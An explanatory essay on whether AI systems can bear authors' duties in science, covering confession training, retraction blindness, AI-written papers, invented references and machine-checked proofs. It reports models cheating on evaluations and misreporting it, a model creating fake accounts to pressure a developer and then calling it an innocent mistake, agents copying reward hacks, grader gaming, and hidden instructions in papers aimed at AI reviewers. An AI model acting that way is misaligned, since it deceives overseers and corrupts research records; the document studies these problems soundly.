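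AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model accurately described what it had done but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that the model may have misunderstood the rule. If so, it was honest about what it did, and asking for a more honest report wouldn't help.

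Reading the models' written reasoning didn't solve the problem either, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead. Those cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings and are the best evidence so far that a model can break a rule it has correctly identified.

A model can also make a false admission. In August 2026 Semafor reported on another AISI test, in which a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a software developer to accept it. The model then told people that this had been an innocent mistake. The test was about offensive hacking, so the testers wanted some of this behavior. But a false admission could do more damage in science than a denial, because colleagues who accept that an error was innocent usually stop investigating.

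### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models more candid by training them to write a "confession" when prompted after an answer, reporting how well the answer followed its instructions. In the confession, the model lists everything the answer was supposed to do, judges whether it did each thing, and notes any doubtful calls. A second model then scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward during training.

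In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, it failed to confess about one breach in eighteen, but if it misbehaved in only 20%, it failed to confess more than one in five. Nearly all these failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake.

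In a second, more impressive experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader, and its answers got worse even as their scores rose. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a coherent false one. The experiments were small, however, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

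Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. They point out that the model, unlike a real informant, gets a reward for confessing and also keeps the one it earned by cheating. Admitting an error usually has consequences for scientists, and fear of them is one reason they put it off. Removing those consequences for a model may well produce more honest reports, which readers of a paper need. But because the model faces no consequences, a perfect record of confession would be evidence that it carries out part of the duty to correct errors, not that anyone can hold it to that duty.

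In OpenAI's scheme, the model also confesses only when the operator asks, and the operator then has to read the confession and act on it. Authors, by contrast, have a duty to correct their errors whether or not anyone asks, including errors that only they could know about.

### Fixing the record

Correcting a paper requires knowing how the work was done, and AI agents often lose track of this while the work is still going on. In the projects described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents lost track of earlier decisions and ran baselines with different settings than their plans specified. One agent wrote a draft without consulting the early files, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. The team eventually made Claude Code write down its decisions at the end of every session.

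An agent would also need at least such a log to answer a critic a year later. OpenAI's confessions cover only the model's most recent answer, when everything relevant is still in its context. So far, the people involved have usually corrected the errors. OpenAI, not its model, withdrew the three faulty mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

### Knowing what has been retracted

The last step, warning people, works only if they act on the warning. Many researchers now use AI systems to summarise the literature, so it matters whether those systems notice retractions.

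Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted other serious concerns. They chose papers that had received a lot of attention online, which gave the model the best chance of having learned about the problems. In September 2024, they gave it each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average rating between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

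When ChatGPT was asked ten times about each of 61 claims from retracted papers, its answers were positive about two-thirds of the time. It sometimes affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. It was more careful with claims about COVID-19.

The team accidentally included two retraction notices among the abstracts it submitted. ChatGPT gave both nearly the lowest possible rating. It could evidently use a warning in the text it was given, but it did not connect a paper with a warning published elsewhere.

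Thelwall repeated the test on the three downloadable models, without access to the web, and this time asked directly whether each paper had been retracted. Of 161 well-known papers retracted before October 2023, GPT-OSS recognised 18%, Gemma 16% and DeepSeek 12%. False reports of retraction were rare, with 55 against nearly 49,000 correct answers on the full texts of sound papers. But the explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right, and some of the false reports included an invented retraction notice with a journal, date and list of plagiarised sources.

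Chatbots in everyday use have done better, though not well. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included retracted and sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts, which suggests that they were partly judging by the author's reputation.

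The tools sold for research did worst in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues, who collected their data between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight of the papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace included the retracted paper in its overview without a warning in eight of the 15 cases. The researchers suggest that these tools may search fixed databases that are seldom updated.

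*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind the question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the retracted papers rather than screened them out.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and a current model that searches the web can look up whether a paper has been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that benchmarks for AI research systems should reward them for doing so. The proposed score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted papers without a warning, so a paper with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted study without a warning, would score 0.95. Mentioning a retracted paper to discuss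 its retraction does not lower the score.

Developers should be able to get this score close to 1 easily, because the lists of retracted papers are public and a short script could check every reference against them. Nobody would think the script owed readers a warning, as human authors do, yet human authors often fail to give one. Thelwall and colleagues cite research showing that papers continue to collect citations after retraction, and that most of those citations are positive. A well-designed tool could soon be more dependable on this part of the duty than the people who are bound by it.

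Warnings may work less well among agents that learn from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on problems in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too.

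Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied it even when it was labeled as rejected. In another experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

Copying a trick is different from believing a false result, and an agent may reasonably guess that a cheat will pass next time even if it failed once. Still, journals normally leave a retracted paper online with a notice, assuming that readers will heed it. If research agents treat a rejected method as one more thing to try, their operators may have to remove bad work from the shared record instead of labelling it.

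## What has happened to AI-written papers that were submitted and published?

In 2025 three groups tested how other scientists would respond to AI-written papers. Many more authors have published a chatbot's text or references without disclosing it, and journals have had to decide how to handle those papers.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The agent comes up with ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code to test them, and writes a paper on the results. In 2025 the team submitted three of the agent's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on ideas that were expected to work but didn't. The workshop was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

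In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe how people chose the three papers. Given the workshop's theme, the system produced about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the team changed the instructions to get more practical ones. The team picked three ideas, had the system carry out each one several times from different random starting points, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

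The team compares its role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, among many others and at greater cost. That is true, but the workshop would then have received many papers that nobody had looked at. The people who did the filtering checked that the code ran and did what the paper described, which is a large part of vouching for a result.

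The workshop had 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The paper reported that a technique for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts had not helped on artificial arithmetic problems. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

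The team had agreed with the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers to withdraw any AI-generated paper that passed review, because they didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for publishing such work. They also agreed to keep the papers off the public site where the conference posts submissions. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved the experiment. Because the organisers knew the paper would be withdrawn, they skipped the final stage of weighing the reviews and making a decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected the paper, but according to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

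The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. One acceptance among three hand-picked papers therefore shows little more than that some of the system's work was good enough for a lenient venue.

The team reviewed the accepted paper and its code themselves and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so a model could have scored well by remembering answers. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted the text. The paper also credited a standard type of neural network to a 2016 source instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

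The paper's description of its method was also unclear. Readers could easily think that the technique acted on the network's internal states, when it acted on the representation of the input. In one of the two reviews the team published, the reviewer makes this mistake and likes the idea. Neither review mentions the overlap in the data, which the reviewers could hardly have found without the code.

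The AI Scientist also includes an Automated Reviewer, which reads a paper five times and combines the verdicts. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers from ICLR 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. They compared it with an experiment from 2021, in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Balanced accuracy was 66% there as well, but the errors went in opposite directions:

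| | Accepted papers that the conference had rejected | Rejected papers that the conference had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 52% | 17% |
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% |

The comparison is rough, because the two conferences had different papers and acceptance rates. But a research agent that used this reviewer to screen its own work would submit about half of the papers that a conference would reject. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so Lu and colleagues may well be right that newer models produce better papers.

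The AI Scientist fulfilled part of the duty to review, but people did most of the vouching. Nobody tested whether it could correct the paper, because the agreed withdrawal was unrelated to errors and the system never had to respond to the faults the team found. The human authors also declared their competing interests (six of the eight were employees of or consultants to Sakana AI), and they would have borne any damage to reputations.

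### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference on 22 October 2025, reversed the usual rule on authorship by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowing people only as co-authors. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers did this because bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI did, which makes it hard to study.

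The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions, according to its organisers' account, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and had three language models review the other 253. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48.

Authors had to complete two checklists, one on methods and ethics and one on how much of the work was done by AI. On the second, they rated hypothesis development, experimental design, data analysis and writing from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). Authors rated every stage D in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers suggest that better papers tended to involve more human work, but the gap amounts to about four accepted papers and could easily be chance. Papers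 that were mostly AI's work at every stage did almost as well as the rest.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* includes this checklist for one of its projects. The researchers gave AI a D for experimental design, for execution and analysis, and for writing. At those stages, they only approved the plan, supplied access codes for a data site, and did a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. This may have been less than 5% of the work, but the sanity check is the part a guarantor needs to do. The checklist measures shares of labour, so readers can't learn from it whether anybody did that check properly.

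Careful human co-authors could catch an AI system's errors. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) describes a study of towing fees in San Francisco by the economist Min Min Fong and colleagues. The AI system kept giving the wrong date for the rule that waived the fees, which Fong discovered by checking the original source. Many other co-authors seem to have been less careful. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference, and only 111 submissions, about 44%, had none flagged as suspicious. Some flags may have been false alarms, because the software flagged anything it could not find. The organisers posted public notices listing examples of the doubtful references.

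The three AI reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored papers from 1 to 6 with the same instructions. Their average scores were 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

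The AI reviewers caught real errors, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. In another submission, all three AI reviewers noticed that the abstract did not match the rest of the paper. But people saw only papers that the AI reviewers had rated well, so nobody knows how many good ones they rejected. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

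Two submissions contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers' software caught both. Such attempts have also appeared in journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper in which a sleuth found an instruction to AI reviewers in tiny, camouflaged type inside a figure. The publisher has retracted the paper.

Authors submitted their papers by 15 September and learned the decisions on 5 October, with no chance to reply to reviews in between. The conference therefore didn't test whether its AI first authors could defend or repair their work, an ability central to the dispute over AI authorship. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a pair of case studies from July, gives some reason to doubt that AI agents can do this. Leading agents wrote machine learning papers with almost unlimited computing power and feedback from AI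 reviewers. Human experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, and the agents handled the engineering well. But the agents were poor at judging when to act on substantive feedback, and when their experiments contradicted a hypothesis, they struggled to find a new approach or abandon a failing one. Two case studies can't settle the question, and newer models may do better.

At Agents4Science, AI systems did most of the reviewing, though people made the final decisions. Only people could vouch for the papers, and the reference check suggests many did not. Human co-authors also had to disclose what AI had done. Two of the five duties, correcting a claim and bearing the consequences of failure, hardly came up, because the conference ended before anyone had much time to challenge the results.

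### Project Rachel

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025), in *Project Rachel*, invented a scholar to find out how the academic world would treat an AI author. They named her Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". AI systems wrote more than ten papers under her name between March and October 2025, on subjects such as ghost authorship and journals' AI policies. The researchers first used a tool for summarising scientific literature and later an agent running on Claude 4.5. They avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where mistakes could do harm.

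The researchers put Rachel So's papers on an ordinary web server instead of submitting them to journals or the usual preprint servers, because the rules there forbid AI authors. They also gave her a profile on Google Scholar, a search engine that indexes documents that look like academic papers. So the experiment doesn't show whether a journal would have noticed that she was not a person.

In August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation without telling the editor why it was a mistake. Later that month a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of the papers. The researchers think the student probably didn't know that an AI system had written it. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another of the papers as its top source on journals' policies towards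 AI-generated content.

The researchers say they were transparent, because every paper states that "Rachel So is an AI scientist". This is a poor disclosure, because people who study AI also call themselves AI scientists, and the next sentence says that "she" focuses on AI's impact on science. The team rejected names like "Rachel AI-Generated" because they feared that stigma against AI would spoil the experiment. As a result, the student and the editor were unwitting subjects. At the workshop where Sakana AI submitted its papers, by contrast, reviewers knew in advance that they might be reading an AI system's work and could opt out.

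The AI systems did one small part of the vouching, because the researchers set them up to cite only works that exist. People chose the topics, published the papers and turned down the invitation to review. If one of the papers proves badly wrong, readers can write to the three researchers, but Rachel So has no career to damage. The invitation is the most worrying result, because editors choose reviewers partly by their publications, and an AI system can now produce a publication list in a few months.

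Monperrus and colleagues want publishers to accept AI authors, with separate identifiers for AI systems and people, and perhaps separate journals for AI-generated research. With such identifiers, the editor would at least have known that the author was an AI system.

### Authors who don't exist

Other people have invented authors without documenting it as an experiment. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that AI-generated papers have appeared under invented names on Zenodo, a public repository, many with dates earlier than their upload. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can get a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic databases use to track papers, and Google Scholar lists the names without checking them.

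Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fakes that Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, discovered by looking at who was citing her. One article was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. None of its six authors existed. She and her co-authors traced more fakes on the preprint server SSRN, which eventually removed all 15, the last four after Retraction Watch asked about them. It isn't clear who was responsible for them. A student whom the fakes often cited said he knew nothing about them.

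Readers of these fake papers have nobody to write to, unlike readers of Rachel So's papers. The person harmed has to find the fake, prove that it is fake and persuade the host to act.

Some journals will publish nonsense even when the author is real. A mathematics educator, tired of spam invitations, had ChatGPT write a paper about pregnant women who crave prime numbers and sent it to the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which published it. Some AI-written papers contain phrases left over from the chatbot's replies. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 analysis, found questionable papers plainly written by ChatGPT alongside reputable research. But leftover text is a poor basis for counting AI-written papers because authors can easily delete it. Researchers have had more success with invented references, which they can check against databases.

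### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references that look real, often by combining genuine authors, journals and words from titles. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, checked 97.1 million references in almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 references to works that don't exist, in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers with at least one rose about tenfold:

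| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Three people checked a sample and found that about 91% of the references the software had flagged were invented. The team did not estimate how many invented references the software missed, and left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier.

For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI used software to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference that didn't seem to exist. If the rate in the full sample held for all of the year's seven million or so publications, more than 110,000 would have such a reference. That rate is about seven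 times what Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. One likely reason is that the *Nature* sample covered every subject and included references outside PubMed.

Both counts are based on references, so neither measures how much of each paper AI wrote. Naddaf and Quill note that people made citation errors long before chatbots existed. But the timing of the increase and the kinds of error point to AI as the main cause.

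### Corrections and retractions

Publishers have corrected or retracted very few of these papers. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected, so publishers had acted on about 45 by the time of the February 2026 audit. Many of the papers were new, and probably nobody had reported them, so this doesn't mean that publishers had refused to correct the rest. But the low correction rate does suggest that authors rarely find and report these errors themselves.

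Journals can act faster once somebody complains. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited a version of his work that didn't exist. He reported it publicly in January 2026, and the journal corrected the paper in March. One of its authors said the reference was a corrupted suggestion from ChatGPT and did not affect the conclusions.

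In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors to explain these references, found their answers unsatisfactory and retracted the editorial on 12 November. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its three faulty mathematics manuscripts within a day, but it had posted them itself and didn't need a journal's agreement.

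Researchers disagree about when an invented reference should lead to retraction. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, want journals to retract every such paper. They argue that authors take responsibility for all of a paper's contents. David Resnik thinks the decision depends on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz, whose team did the analysis, prefers corrections for papers with one or two incidental cases, which make up 91% of those the team found, and retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the invented references. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

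Resnik and Topaz are right that one false reference in an introduction may not affect the findings. But it shows that the authors didn't check something easy to check, which is a reason to doubt the parts that readers can't check. Publishers can deal with this by asking the authors what happened, as they did in the dental and education cases. The dental authors could explain the error and the journal corrected it, while the editors in the education case could not and lost their article. Chris Graf, who heads research integrity at Springer Nature, says the publisher likewise corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest is sound.

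Publishers could prevent most of these cases by checking references automatically before peer review, as Topaz and colleagues recommend. Several already use or are testing software that does this. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He worries more about AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Software that only looks up titles would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support, and somebody has to read the paper to find out.

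## Does a machine-checked proof still need someone to answer for it?

Mathematicians have software that checks the argument itself, which goes much further than looking up references. In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and step as code, usually in the language Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the program accepts a proof, it may seem that nobody needs to vouch for it.

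In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced so much new mathematics that this became a practical question. Two researchers adopted a proof by an Anthropic model and published it under their own names. OpenAI released hundreds of papers by its own model. A mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean, without a paper.

### Two researchers adopt a proof

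3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. An algorithm can do this in about n² steps, and computer scientists believed that nobody could get the exponent below 2. They believed something similar about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. The evidence for these beliefs was mostly that people had tried to do better and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes a draft from two years earlier that lists this as its first reason.

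An internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for both problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who specialise in such problems, published them on 5 October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The exponents fall only to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², so the practical gain is negligible. But any fixed drop in the exponent refutes the belief. The key step is a faster way to compute selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast enough method for an equivalent problem would speed up both 3SUM and the search for shortest routes.

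Alman and Vassilevska Williams state on the first page that they did not come up with the proof, but they revised it heavily. The model had reinvented results it could have cited, used unnecessary algebra and left out many references, and its algorithm relied on random choices. They added citations, removed the randomness, extended the result to a further problem and rewrote the argument for readers outside the specialty.

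Resnik and colleagues advise scientists to contribute more to an AI-conducted study before signing it. In this case the extra work helped readers and gave the two signers the understanding they need to defend the proof, so it was more than a formality to satisfy a journal. Anyone who is stuck on a step can write to the signers, whose reputations would suffer if the proof failed.

This arrangement needs experts who know the right field and have the time. Anthropic had one proof and chose whom to ask. A company with hundreds of proofs would need hundreds of such people, and most of them would have to put aside their own research.

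### A company releases 722 papers

On 6 October OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts without waiting for anyone to adopt them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI warned in its introduction to the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The warning was candid, but it meant that OpenAI was not vouching for any particular paper that lacked a formal proof.

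The warning proved justified within a day. According to Retraction Watch, one manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and two others used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. *OpenAI withdraws three mathematics papers over a sign error* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ, reports that the company attached an explanation of the gap to each one. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. It had promised to keep every earlier version public, so its notices do most of what a good retraction notice does by letting readers see what was withdrawn and why.

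None of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof. Lean would have rejected an argument that failed because of a wrong sign, so checking the proofs in Lean could have prevented the withdrawals.

By 9 October OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts. That count is a poor guide to how many of the others contain errors, because nobody could have read them all in three days. A spokesperson described the corrections as part of an iterative process, like work on any other research manuscript. But researchers normally do much of that work before they release a manuscript, and OpenAI left more of it to readers.

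Those readers have trouble getting answers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, the response described it as "a serious hallucination". OpenAI can correct a paper, but if nobody there understands the argument, the company can only pass questions about it to a model or an outside expert.

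### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a body of Lean code, with no paper.

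The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Two of those files contain the entire claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. One states the theorems, and the other proves them using results from the remaining files.

Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

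1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file, a raw export of the proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
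4. *The proof is valid.* Several checking programs, some by outside contributors in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The fourth check guards against errors in Lean itself. A small program called the kernel must approve every Lean proof, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. AI models have become good at finding such bugs, and the Lean developers had to deal with several in August. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

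Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it is sound if set theory is consistent. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the checker and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. So Claude also wrote one of the programs that accepted its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would be worrying if the certificate depended on con-leche alone, but Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof, and both it and the outside checkers accepted the Riemann proof directly.

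The people who certified the proof had not followed its argument, but they had done the checks that their claim required, so their word is a good reason to believe the theorem. They are better guarantors of its truth than many co-authors are of papers they helped to write. If somebody found a flaw in the checks, the communities that signed the statement would have to answer for it. So people vouched even for this machine-checked result, but readers did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude.

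### Does the formal statement match the claim?

A program can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

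Lean would expose that mistake, since nobody could prove a false statement. A statement that is weaker than the author claims is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with such code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

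The same difficulty arose over the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n in the worst case. In late October OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic disclosed that AI models had compared its formal proof with the printed one. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so this comparison adds little assurance. A person who reads Lean could compare the two statements without understanding the proof.

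Some statements need much more human checking than others. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already had all the definitions. The company Axiom has also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind its statement, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. Axiom's successful proof is itself strong evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong list would probably make the theorem false.

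### Credit, explanation and questions

A proof checker accepts a step no matter whose idea it was. The 3SUM proof uses an approach that Vassilevska Williams had suggested to her students years earlier. One of them had tried it on several constructions and written up the failures in unpublished notes. A reader of the model's original proof would not have learned any of this, partly because the model left out many references.

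Disputes over credit can be much more bitter. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a formal proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The formal proof gives everyone good reason to believe the theorem, but it has no bearing on the allegation. Settling that would take records and people willing to answer questions about them.

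Explanation is also largely missing. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge had Claude write out the Riemann proof in ordinary language and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He is still absorbing the mathematics behind the proof and plans to write a proper version once he can simplify it. Until then, he may be able to explain only partly why the theorem is true, although he published the proof.

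Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, explains why this matters even when nobody doubts the result. Mathematicians want to see which assumption is crucial and which part of the argument might generalise, and students learn by reading proofs. He therefore thinks that someone who turns fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument deserves credit for it, separate from the credit for generating or verifying the proof. He has built a site where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to examine, and has posted some he had not fully checked. Nobody vouches for such a proof at first, but readers know this and can add their own verdicts.

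Formal proofs can also go unused. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in formal proof discuss a company's AI-generated formalisation of results on sphere packing. The team already working on the 8-dimensional result found it easier to throw the company's code away than to clean it up. The seven are optimistic about AI in mathematics, but they think a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none.

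Their argument is strongest for theorems that nobody doubted. A certificate for an open problem has immediate value even if nobody understands the proof. For example, mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a certificate for the hypothesis would make those results unconditional.

### What mathematicians ask of AI companies

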